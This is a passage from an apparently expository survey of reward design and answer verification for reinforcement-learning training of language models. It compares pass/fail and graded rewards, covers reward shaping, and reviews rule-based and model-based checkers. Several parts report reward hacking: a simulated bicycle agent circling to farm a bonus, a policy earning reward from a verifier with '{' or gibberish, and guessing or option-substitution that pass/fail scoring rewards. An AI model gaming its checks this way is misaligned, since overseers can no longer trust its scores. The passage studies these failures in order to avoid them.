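| 1.5 billion | 13.87% | 0.04 | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09% | 0.79 | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45% | 0.28 | 8.82% | 16.99 |

On trivia, the gap almost vanished at every model size. Song and colleagues think this is because a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking adds little. On Sudoku, self-checking nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but did nothing for the smaller ones, even though the puzzles were only four by four and a short program could have checked every grid perfectly. After seeing the results, the researchers suggested that the smaller models' pretraining data included plenty of mathematics-checking but little Sudoku-checking. A task that is easy to check in theory may therefore still be too hard for a particular verifier.

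When models trained repeatedly on answers they had approved themselves, the gap on school mathematics fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) also fell for large k, possibly because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), a later study, complicates the result on trivia. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, though in most models recall later caught up. Further training on unrelated facts reopened or widened the gap between the two, because recall deteriorated faster than recognition. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on stock prices, basketball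 scores and lottery numbers, with recall catching up earliest on the best-documented facts. These findings don't directly contradict those of Song and colleagues, who measured the benefit of filtering a model's own answers, because Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether a model could judge answers supplied to it.

Davidson and colleagues also found that after they replaced an old fact with a new one, models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If a model with this weakness were used to judge medical advice, it could reward a treatment that doctors have abandoned.

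### Why a simpler reward helps

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, used the gap in difficulty between producing and checking an answer to explain a puzzle about RLHF. Developers could skip the reward model and train a policy directly on people's choices, using a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). Training a reward model first cannot add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and policy can represent equivalent sets of functions.

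The indirect route worked better in practice. The researchers compared both routes on summarising online posts, using the same preference data, starting model and optimiser. For the indirect route, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, stayed roughly 10 to 12 points higher as they varied the amount of preference data.

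Their explanation is that the reward is often simpler than the policy, so a model can learn it from fewer examples. In a maze, for example, a model can learn the reward just by seeing that people prefer paths that reach the exit without passing through a wall. Learning the policy directly requires examples that establish the right direction at every junction. Reinforcement learning can then work out the directions from the learned reward, and it only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Consistent with this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

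If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when the reward is no simpler than the policy. The researchers tested this in two ways:

- They made the policy simpler by asking for two-word summaries. The lead of the indirect route shrank to about one point.
- They made the reward more complicated by using ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one that a person wrote. To predict this score, a reward model would in effect have to memorise the human summary for every prompt, and a policy with that knowledge could simply write the summary out. The indirect route gave no improvement, although more direct training still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

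Both results fit the explanation, though they come from one kind of task and each change altered more than the gap. They also concern rewards that a model has to learn. A program with access to the human summaries can compute ROUGE-L without learning anything, just as a program with an answer key can mark a competition problem it cannot solve. But a reward model given only the problem and a final integer would have to solve the problem, which is what the policy is being trained to do.

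## Should success be scored pass/fail or by degree?

Even when a check is reliable and easy to run, the designer must choose how to turn its results into a score. A program that runs 121 tests on a patch can return 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, or it can return the fraction that pass. On a hard task the first option is a *sparse* reward, because nearly every attempt gets the same score, usually 0. A *dense* reward gives different scores to more of the attempts, or gives separate credit to the steps within one attempt. Under Wei's verifier's law, a continuous score is one of the five properties that make a task easy to train on. Experiments with language models support this mainly for tasks that the model almost never solves.

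### How much a pass/fail score can teach

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p, and GRPO samples G attempts at it. The group teaches nothing if every attempt succeeds, which has probability pᴳ, or if every attempt fails, which has probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The chance of a mixed group, one that contains both outcomes, is therefore

P(mixed) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

The average information in one verdict, measured in bits, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Both quantities fall quickly as successes become rare:

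| Success rate p | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed | Information per attempt (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.01 |

The formulas are symmetric, so a problem the policy solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. Larger groups help, but at p = 0.001 a group needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of including at least one success. A rare success gets a large advantage, +3.87 if it is the only one among 16 attempts.

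Uninformative groups, in which all the scores are identical, are common. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems, with up to four tries per problem and feedback between tries. Under a pass/fail reward, 60% to 70% of groups were uninformative.

An obvious remedy is to train on problems that the policy solves about half the time. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), Singh, Chen and colleagues tested this on six small models. A predictor that took little compute estimated the success rate on 24 candidate mathematics problems, and training used the six closest to 50% plus two random ones. The share of groups containing both successes and failures rose by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting with the standard learning rate. But on the main pool of problems, accuracy improved significantly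 for only two of the six models, by 1.7 and 0.8 points.

The gains came mostly where the candidates' predicted success rate averaged below 50%, so that selection steered training towards easier problems. Where the average was above 50%, selection steered training towards harder problems and brought no significant gain. Singh and colleagues noticed this pattern after their first studies, and it held in five of six preregistered tests. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the selection method. A policy needs mixed groups to learn from a pass/fail score, but adding more of them does not reliably improve learning.

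### Partial credit for partly working code

Code is a natural place to try a graded score, because running the tests already gives the fraction passed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models on 3,521 programming problems, using either a pass/fail reward or the pass rate. They kept everything else the same for both rewards, including 768 updates and 16 attempts per problem. They trained one of the models with two algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others but does not divide by the spread. The results below are percentages of 403 new problems.

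| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, pass/fail | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO on the DeepSeek model, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but the lead faded. The two rewards also led to nearly the same set of solved training problems. Both runs solved 2,650, neither solved 774, and they differed on only 97. The evidence that partial credit brought no lasting benefit is stronger than the evidence that it does harm, which rests on differences of a point or two on 403 problems, though pass@16 was lower with partial credit in all four comparisons.

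Li and colleagues suggest that the early lead, which was much weaker under RLOO, may arise because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can turn a tiny difference in partial credit into a large update. If 15 attempts each pass 50 of 100 tests and a sixteenth passes 51, the sixteenth gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a single complete success among 15 failures.

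The pass-rate reward was certainly denser. Among groups with any difference in scores, 77.5% contained at least three distinct values. To find out whether the resulting updates pointed in a useful direction, the researchers ran a test on 392 problems:

1. They chose problems for which none of the 16 attempts passed every test, but for which a stronger model had found a complete solution.
2. They made one small GRPO update using the pass rates of the failed attempts.
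3. They measured whether the update had made the complete solution more probable.

The average change was close to zero because some of the failed attempts pushed the policy towards the complete solution and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled out. Adding a rewritten copy of the complete solution to the group produced a clear increase under either reward.

One problem is to compute a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries of a given matrix, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied everything together and then divided by each entry in turn. The huge integers made it too slow, but it passed 84% of the tests before it timed out. Another attempt had a logical error and passed fewer tests, but needed only a small fix. The pass-rate reward therefore discouraged the second attempt and reinforced the first, whose approach could not lead to a full solution.

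To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed attempts into fixable ones, which needed only a small patch, and unfixable ones, which had a different core algorithm, took a shortcut fitted to the tests, or were hopelessly inefficient. Of the 392 problems, 318 had failures of both kinds. In 36.5% of those 318, the best-scoring unfixable attempt passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable one. In 57.4% of all 392, at least one unfixable attempt had a positive advantage while a fixable one had a negative advantage. These figures depend on the judge model and on a single reference solution per problem, so they may count some promising alternative approaches as unfixable.

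Partial credit also depends on how many tests of each kind the suite contains. Wang and colleagues found that for 53% of the problems in their collection, more than 90% of the tests were easy before training, meaning that over 80% of the model's attempts passed each one. Suppose 95 of 100 tests are easy and five cover a difficult case. An attempt that passes only the easy tests scores 0.95. An attempt that handles the difficult case but fails ten easy tests because of a slip scores 0.90, even though it does what the policy has yet to learn.

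Their remedy gives each test a weight

w = exp(−αρ) / (N(ρ) + δ),

where ρ is the share of current attempts that pass the test, N(ρ) estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate, α sets how strongly to favour hard tests, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator favours tests that few attempts pass, and the denominator stops a crowd of similar tests from dominating the score. A separate pass/fail reward for the whole suite keeps training focused on complete solutions. On a set of problems from the Codeforces competition site, with up to four tries each, accuracy varied widely with the reward:

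| Reward | Codeforces accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw pass rate alone | 29.41% |
| Standard pass/fail | 31.61% |
| Reweighted tests alone | 37.62% |
| Reweighted tests plus pass/fail | 40.44% |

*Beyond Binary* therefore supports Li and colleagues' view that the raw pass rate can do worse than pass/fail. The full method's 8.83-point gain also overstates the value of partial credit, because the method made other changes, such as favoring solutions that take fewer tries. With those changes but no partial credit, accuracy was 34.68%, so partial credit accounts for about six of the 8.83 points.

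Li and colleagues had also tried giving harder tests more weight, and found no gain. They used other models to sort tests into three difficulty classes, whereas Wang and colleagues recalculated the weights from the policy's own attempts and corrected for the number of similar tests. When the policy had only one try per problem, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, Wang and colleagues' full method beat pass/fail by an average of just 1.26 points across six benchmarks, so the two studies' findings are closer than their titles suggest.

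A raw pass rate can be a badly misleading score for a code change in a repository. Most of the tests may only check that nothing else has broken, and an empty patch passes all of those. If 111 of 121 tests are of this kind, an empty patch scores 0.92, while a patch that fixes the bug but breaks 12 other tests scores 0.90.

### Problems that the model never solves

A pass/fail reward gives no signal when p is 0, however many groups the training run samples. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied such a case using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in its pretraining data. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept robots carrying a particular sequence of coloured tape, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.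 A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

Neither reward worked alone. Pass/fail training stalled, as the formula predicts. Training on the pass rate improved partial scores for about 100 updates and then levelled off, with the rate of complete solutions below 0.01%. Sun and colleagues then used the pass rate only as a warm-up before switching to pass/fail. The rate of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose abruptly to almost 100%. The trained model also solved the test puzzles.

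The warm-up only had to make the model succeed occasionally. Each update used 768 attempts, so even a 0.1% success rate would give the pass/fail reward nearly one complete solution to reinforce per update, on average. But the recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the pass rate rose modestly but complete solutions never appeared.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025), a model is given a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and has to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. When the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded. Ordinary training failed, and so did a method that encourages varied attempts and two that give credit for individual steps.

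The methods with step-level credit failed because they credit a step only if it raises the chance of eventual success, which they estimate by sampling continuations. If every continuation fails, the estimate is zero both before and after each step, so no step gets any credit. The Manufactoria tests, by contrast, could score an attempt even when the model had never produced a complete solution.

Prakash and Buvanesh also tried taking the estimates from stronger helper models that solved 65% or 85% of the hard graphs. About half or more of the steps then got some credit, but the policy still failed, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the helpers' abilities were too different from the policy's.

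Making half of the training problems easier, using graphs with five branches of five nodes, did work. The reward stayed pass/fail, and the model eventually learned to solve the hard graphs as well. But the easier problems had to require the same skill. With two-branch graphs, the model learned to try only two branches, and with two-node paths, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. Neither habit helped on the hard graphs. Sun and colleagues found the same with Manufactoria. Practice on one family of pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the target family, while practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

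A hint can serve the same purpose as an easier problem. In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in languages such as Thai and Korean, using mathematics problems the models could already solve in English. If every attempt at a problem in the target language failed, the model got the first 200 or so tokens of one of its own correct English solutions and tried again. The researchers kept the new attempts for training if at least one succeeded. The hints, combined with a filter that removed problems the model could not reliably solve in English, raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language by 3.3 to 6.0 percentage points.

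### Do starting success rates explain the conflict?

Li and colleagues tried a warm-up much like the one that worked on Manufactoria, using the pass rate as the reward for 256 updates and pass/fail for the remaining 512. It scored 40.6% on pass@1 and 57.8% on pass@16, almost the same as using pass/fail throughout. This may be because a warm-up helps only if the model starts with almost no successes.

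Some evidence supports this. Many problems in Li and colleagues' training set were within the model's reach. About 77% had at least one successful attempt by the end under either reward, so the model had plenty to learn from with pass/fail scoring and no warm-up. By contrast, all the Manufactoria puzzles in the target family started with no successful attempts.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because 774 of Li and colleagues' training problems remained unsolved under both rewards. If a zero success rate were enough for partial credit to help, the model should have solved a good number of them with the pass-rate reward. One likely reason it did not is that the Manufactoria puzzles share a strategy, so a success on one puzzle helps with the rest, whereas a mixed collection of programming problems requires many different strategies. The model also saw each Manufactoria puzzle about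 29 times between the warm-up and the sudden improvement, compared with about nine times for each problem in Li and colleagues' pass/fail stage. Sun and colleagues warn that a large mixed collection dilutes the signal from its hardest problems.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that a model's starting success rate alone determines how well pass/fail training works. A 7-billion-parameter model that produced an exact film quotation 3.5% of the time reached 99.9% after training with a pass/fail reward. A different model of similar size started at 3.9% on an AIME problem that asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, but pass/fail training raised its success rate only to 10.2%.

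Partial credit raised the success rate to 92.2%. A judge model looked for five intermediate results from a known solution, and later results earned exponentially more. This shows how much an accurate graded score can achieve, but the score was designed for a single problem with a known solution. When the model had first been trained to avoid the correct answer, its success rate stayed at zero under both rewards, even though its partial-credit score rose to about 0.6.

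The quotation task also showed that scoring by closeness can help or hurt. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% reached 10% with pass/fail scoring and nearly 50% when it was scored by how few edits its output needed to match the quotation. But when the researchers first taught a model the quotation, scoring by closeness led to fewer exact matches than pass/fail, probably because near misses still scored almost as high as exact matches.

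Partial credit is thus more likely to help when the starting success rate is low, but the score also has to track progress towards a complete solution. An experiment could separate these two factors by grouping problems by starting success rate and comparing the two-stage recipe with pass/fail scoring within each group.

### The price of scoring every step

A *process reward* scores individual steps, whereas an *outcome reward* scores only the result. If a solution to a competition problem has nine good steps and an error in the tenth, GRPO with an outcome reward lowers the probability of all ten.

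Singh and colleagues cut each solution at five points and sampled four continuations from each cut to estimate the value of each part. If two of the four continuations reach the correct answer from one cut and three of four do from the next, the text between the cuts gets a credit of +0.25. This method doesn't require anyone to label steps by hand, but the continuations made up 91% of the tokens generated in the training run.

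With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whether the method looked good depended on what the researchers held equal:

| Basis of comparison | Step-level credit minus outcome-only reward |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

The same token budget allowed 50 updates with step-level credit and 584 with the outcome reward. The gap was smaller at equal training time because the continuations are quick to generate in large batches and the policy never trains on them. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the shortfall at equal tokens to 6.8 points. The researchers also trained four versions of step-level credit for as long as the outcome-only model took to use up the token budget, and none beat that model. The models were small and their solutions were short, so the result may not carry over to tasks with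 hundreds of steps, where there is more to gain from locating the mistake.

A *critic*, a network that predicts the chance of success from an unfinished attempt, removes the need to sample continuations. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained a critic for models that answer questions by searching. They ran it only when the model finished writing a query, finished extracting information from the results, or gave its answer. Each part of the attempt gets credit equal to the change in predicted success over that part, except the last, which gets the final pass/fail reward minus the last prediction.

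Suppose the critic starts at 0.3, rises to 0.7 after a good search, and falls to 0.4 when the model's extraction leaves out the key fact, and the final answer is wrong. The search gets +0.4, the extraction −0.3 and the answer −0.4. An outcome reward alone would penalize the good search too. Averaged over three sets of search questions, the method beat the best other reinforcement learning method by 6.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 9.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter one.

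Search questions suit this approach because each attempt has only a few boundaries, and a search result can greatly change the chance of success. In Singh and colleagues' mathematics experiments, one form of critic gained 0.7 points when token counts were equal but lost 0.7 points when training time was equal, because fitting the critic also took time.

### Shaping a reward without changing the goal

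Adding a reward for progress can change which policy is optimal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) recounts an earlier experiment in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for moving towards its destination. Moving away carried no penalty, so the agent learned to ride in small circles near the start, collecting the bonus on each lap.

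They showed how to add credit without creating such an incentive. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising each state s is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an additional reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a better state earns credit, and moving back returns it. Over a complete attempt with states s₀ to s_T, the discounted total is

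γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because all the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential of every final state is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. It is the same for every attempt from that starting state, so every policy keeps its place in the ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that when the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, only rewards of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

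For a coding agent that edits a repository in several steps, Φ could be the fraction of tests that currently pass. Suppose two edits raise the fraction from 0 to 0.6 and then to 0.8, and the agent submits the patch with some tests still failing. With γ = 1, the edits earn +0.6 and +0.2, and submission earns −0.8. The total is 0, as it would be under pass/fail, but the rewards along the way identify which edits made progress. Under the pass-rate reward that Li and colleagues tested, the same patch would earn 0.8.

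Because of this cancellation, this kind of shaping does nothing in standard GRPO if the trainer adds up the credit for each response. Every response to the same prompt would gain or lose the same amount, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the trainer has to assign the credit to individual steps instead. The changes in predicted success that Kumar and colleagues used have this form, with γ = 1 and the critic's prediction as the potential. If the potential is the policy's own chance of success, it is 0 everywhere on an unsolved task, as in the star-graph experiment. Shaping that keeps the goal intact can therefore help only if the designer has some other knowledge of which states are promising.

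### Why pass/fail rewards confident guessing

A pass/fail reward gives 0 both to a wrong answer and to an admission of ignorance. An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3, so guessing is always at least as good as declining. The score also doesn't depend on how certain the answer sounds. In medical advice, a confident wrong diagnosis could do far more harm than a suggestion to see a doctor.

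One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the answer's chance of being correct exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 80% for a penalty of 4. This teaches the policy when to decline but not how to report its uncertainty.

Mehul Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), instead have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

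c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in forecasts. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the policy does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that probability. With p = 0.3, reporting 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while reporting 90% earns −0.27.

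The logarithmic score, another penalty for bad forecasts, also favours honest probabilities, but adding it to the correctness reward can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary pass/fail training made models' stated confidence less reliable, while their reward made it more reliable without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions not used in training. Their reward still needs a pass/fail check of each answer, so it does not make correctness easier to verify.

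### When the scale is the goal

A graded score is safe when every increase in it is an improvement the designer wants. Wei's hexagon-packing puzzle meets this condition, since the size of the outer hexagon is exactly what the designer wants to reduce. The scoring program must still rank every packing with overlapping hexagons below every valid one, or the policy could improve its score by letting the hexagons overlap.

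Locating an object in a picture is similar. The usual score is the area the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, and Verma describes using it as a graded reward. If both boxes are 10 units square and the prediction is 2 units too far to the right, the score is 80/120, or 0.67. An error of 5 units lowers it to 50/150, or 0.33. The prediction with the smaller error is better if the purpose is to outline the object accurately. But all boxes that miss the object completely score 0, so even this reward is sparse for a model that cannot yet roughly locate the object.

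Closeness means much less for an integer answer. If the correct answer is 117, an answer of 116 may come from a small slip or from nonsense, and rewarding numerical closeness would teach the policy to estimate. For a code change meant to make a program faster, running time is a good graded score among patches that pass every test. The fraction of tests passed is only a rough guide to how close a broken patch is to working. A weighted list of criteria for medical advice is a safe graded score only if the designer would accept every trade-off the weights allow, including any that let several helpful details make up for a dangerous one.

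## What changes when a correct answer can take many forms?

A pass/fail score depends on the verifier recognising correct answers. That is easy when the answer is 117, because there is hardly any other way to write it. But many questions have one right answer that can be written in many ways. "1/2", "0.5", "50%" and "one half" are all the same number, and a fair verifier has to accept each of them while rejecting 0.51.

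### Extract, normalise, compare

A rule-based checker for mathematics usually works in three steps. Suppose the answer key has "1/2" and the policy ends its response with 0.5.

1. **Extract.** The program looks for the final answer, usually in a box that the prompt told the policy to use. If the box is missing, a strict program finds no answer and returns 0.
2. **Normalise.** It removes spaces, dollar signs and other details that don't affect the value, and converts common variants to one notation.
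3. **Compare.** The simplest program tests whether the two strings are identical. "0.5" and "1/2" are not, so the correct answer scores 0. A more capable program converts both to numbers, or uses algebra software to check that they are equal.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four configurations of widely used checkers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection would be an error and nobody needed to judge it. Xin tested each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting it was meant to handle.

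| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% |
| Cascade of exact match, numerical comparison and algebra | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% |

The last two rows show two settings of the same software, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. When the rewriting changed a fraction to a decimal or the reverse, the string normaliser rejected 25.4% of the rewritten answers and the plain-expression setting rejected 19.1%.

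Most of the errors were more trivial than that. Both Math-Verify settings accepted one half in LaTeX but rejected it when a full stop was added. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures, which Xin takes as evidence that the main problem is tidying up strings, not parsing difficult mathematics. But about half of that setting's test cases changed spaces or punctuation, so a large share of the failures would be of this kind anyway. The setting failed about as often on rewritten sets (37.5%) as on changes to spaces or punctuation (37.2%).

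The cascade crashed or otherwise returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers, and accepted the rest. It also accepted some wrong answers because, to allow for rounding, it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. AIME answers only go up to 999, so this error would never appear there.

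Better software cannot remove every error, because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that rejected 45° because the key had π/4. These are the same angle, but a program that compares only the answers cannot tell that π/4 is an angle in radians. Such a program can also accept a wrong answer. For example, 12/36 equals 1/3, but it is wrong if the question asks for 12/36 in its lowest terms.

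### How many correct answers fail?

Xin's percentages describe an artificial mixture of rewritings, and a real policy might rarely put a full stop in the box. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on responses that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had actually written. GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample. Almost everything the checkers accepted was correct. Their *recall*, the share of correct answers that they accepted, was much less impressive outside mathematics:

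| Checker | Recall, mathematics (average of four datasets) | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The science collection covers subjects such as physics and finance, whose answers are more varied and less structured. Recall on mathematics also fell as the model writing the answers became stronger. The researchers think it fell because only strong models solve the complex questions, whose answers are harder to match. A checker that works well early in a project may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

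Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. This is compatible with a recall of 0.86, because recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, while 38.5% is a share of its rejections. If 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, a checker with that recall rejects 112 correct responses and 200 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections in *TinyV* was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

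When the checker rejects correct answers during training, it wastes the most valuable attempts. On a hard problem, perhaps one attempt in a group of eight is correct, and if the checker rejects it, GRPO gets no training signal from the group. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems. When language models re-marked the same attempts, that share fell to 35%.

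If the checker accepts some correct attempts in a group and rejects others, the policy learns to write answers in the accepted form. This may be harmless, or even useful, when the form is a box around the answer. But Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. The policy can only learn an accepted form if it sometimes produces one, and when the answer is a sentence, the policy may be unlikely to word it as the answer key does.

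### Multiple choice rewards guessing

A developer can avoid the matching problem by listing possible answers and asking the policy to choose one by letter. Letters are trivial to compare, but a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, compared with 0.1% on the AIME, where answers are integers from 0 to 999.

If a policy guesses at random on a question with four options, a group of 16 attempts has a 99% chance of containing both successes and failures. The differences in score are due to luck, yet the question looks like an excellent training problem by the measure used for pass/fail rewards. GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guesses. Over many groups these updates should largely cancel out, since no particular line of reasoning makes a lucky guess more likely, but they add noise. Guessing also weakens the signal from questions that the policy can sometimes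 solve. If sound reasoning always leads to the right option and unsound reasoning finds it a quarter of the time, their expected rewards are 1 and 0.25, instead of 1 and 0.

Multiple-choice options can also teach the wrong skill. A policy asked to solve an equation can substitute each option until one works, earning full reward without being able to solve it. Adding more options makes guessing less likely to succeed but doesn't prevent substitution. Researchers could measure the damage directly by training one model with the options and another without them, then comparing the two on questions that have none.

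Guessing inflates test scores too. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four options per question. If a model can work out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. One model that Huang and colleagues trained started at 36.4%, which by this formula means it could work out only about 15% of the answers.

### A model that judges equivalence

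A language model can compare answers that no rule covers. Given the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, it only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, which is usually much easier than solving the problem. For example, a small model can convert 45° to π/4 even if it couldn't have found the angle itself.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained for this purpose. It runs only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer, and it adds 6% overhead to training. Across four benchmarks, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 51.8% to 54.5%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 57.2% to 60.0%.

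Much of this gain comes from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, which the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard to match. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also trained on questions known to produce false negatives, so training on an ordinary set of questions should produce a smaller gain. However, the other three benchmarks were marked by a rule-based checker, which may have rejected some correct answers from the models trained with TinyV.

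Developers often take the simpler option of training only on questions whose answers are easy to match. In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on such questions and 58.6% after training on questions with harder-to-match answers. Both runs used the same rule-based checker. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, but the result suggests that training only on easily matched answers can leave a policy less prepared for other questions.

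Huang and colleagues also added a model verifier after a rule-based checker. The combination raised average accuracy on mathematics from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by 25.7%. On general science, where the rules had missed more than half of the correct answers, a different model verifier raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 41.4% to 45.0%.

A model verifier can also accept nonsense. When the researchers fine-tuned their own verifier, it became better at marking a fixed set of answers but worse as a source of reward. After about 450 updates, the policy began earning rewards by answering with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. In the science experiment, the model trained with this verifier finished at 35.9%, slightly below where it had started. xVerify, a verifier that gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, did not have this problem in a mathematics run,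 and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. It is also far more accurate than Math-Verify at marking answers, yet Gupta and Joshi report that using it as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points.

### Testing what an answer does

Two correct patches for the same bug may share no changed lines, so SWE-bench runs tests instead of comparing a patch with the human fix.

The same idea works for some mathematics. A checker rejected the correct answer n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 because the key gave it as C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. Setting n = 10 gives 210 for both. Agreement at one value could be a coincidence, but both are polynomials of degree 4, so agreement at any five different values proves they are identical.

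Testing can also handle questions with several correct answers, where checking for equivalence to a single reference answer would reject some of them. For example, 101 and 103 are both correct if a problem asks for a prime number above 100. A program can check that a number is prime and above 100 without a reference answer.

Tests can run into the same matching problem when a program has more than one correct output. If a function may return its results in any order, a test that checks for one order will reject correct code. It is hard to write tests that are neither too strict nor too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the known correct patch. Tests can also accept wrong programs, and they only work for answers that a computer can run or evaluate.

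### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes VeriFree, a method that needs no checker during training. The policy writes its reasoning, and the training program inserts the reference answer in place of the policy's own. The reward is the probability that the policy would have written the reference answer.

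To see why this can replace a checker, let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the policy's answer and y* the reference. An exact-match reward is 1 if y = y* and 0 otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning, its expected value is

Σ π(y|x, z) · 1[y = y*] = π(y*|x, z),

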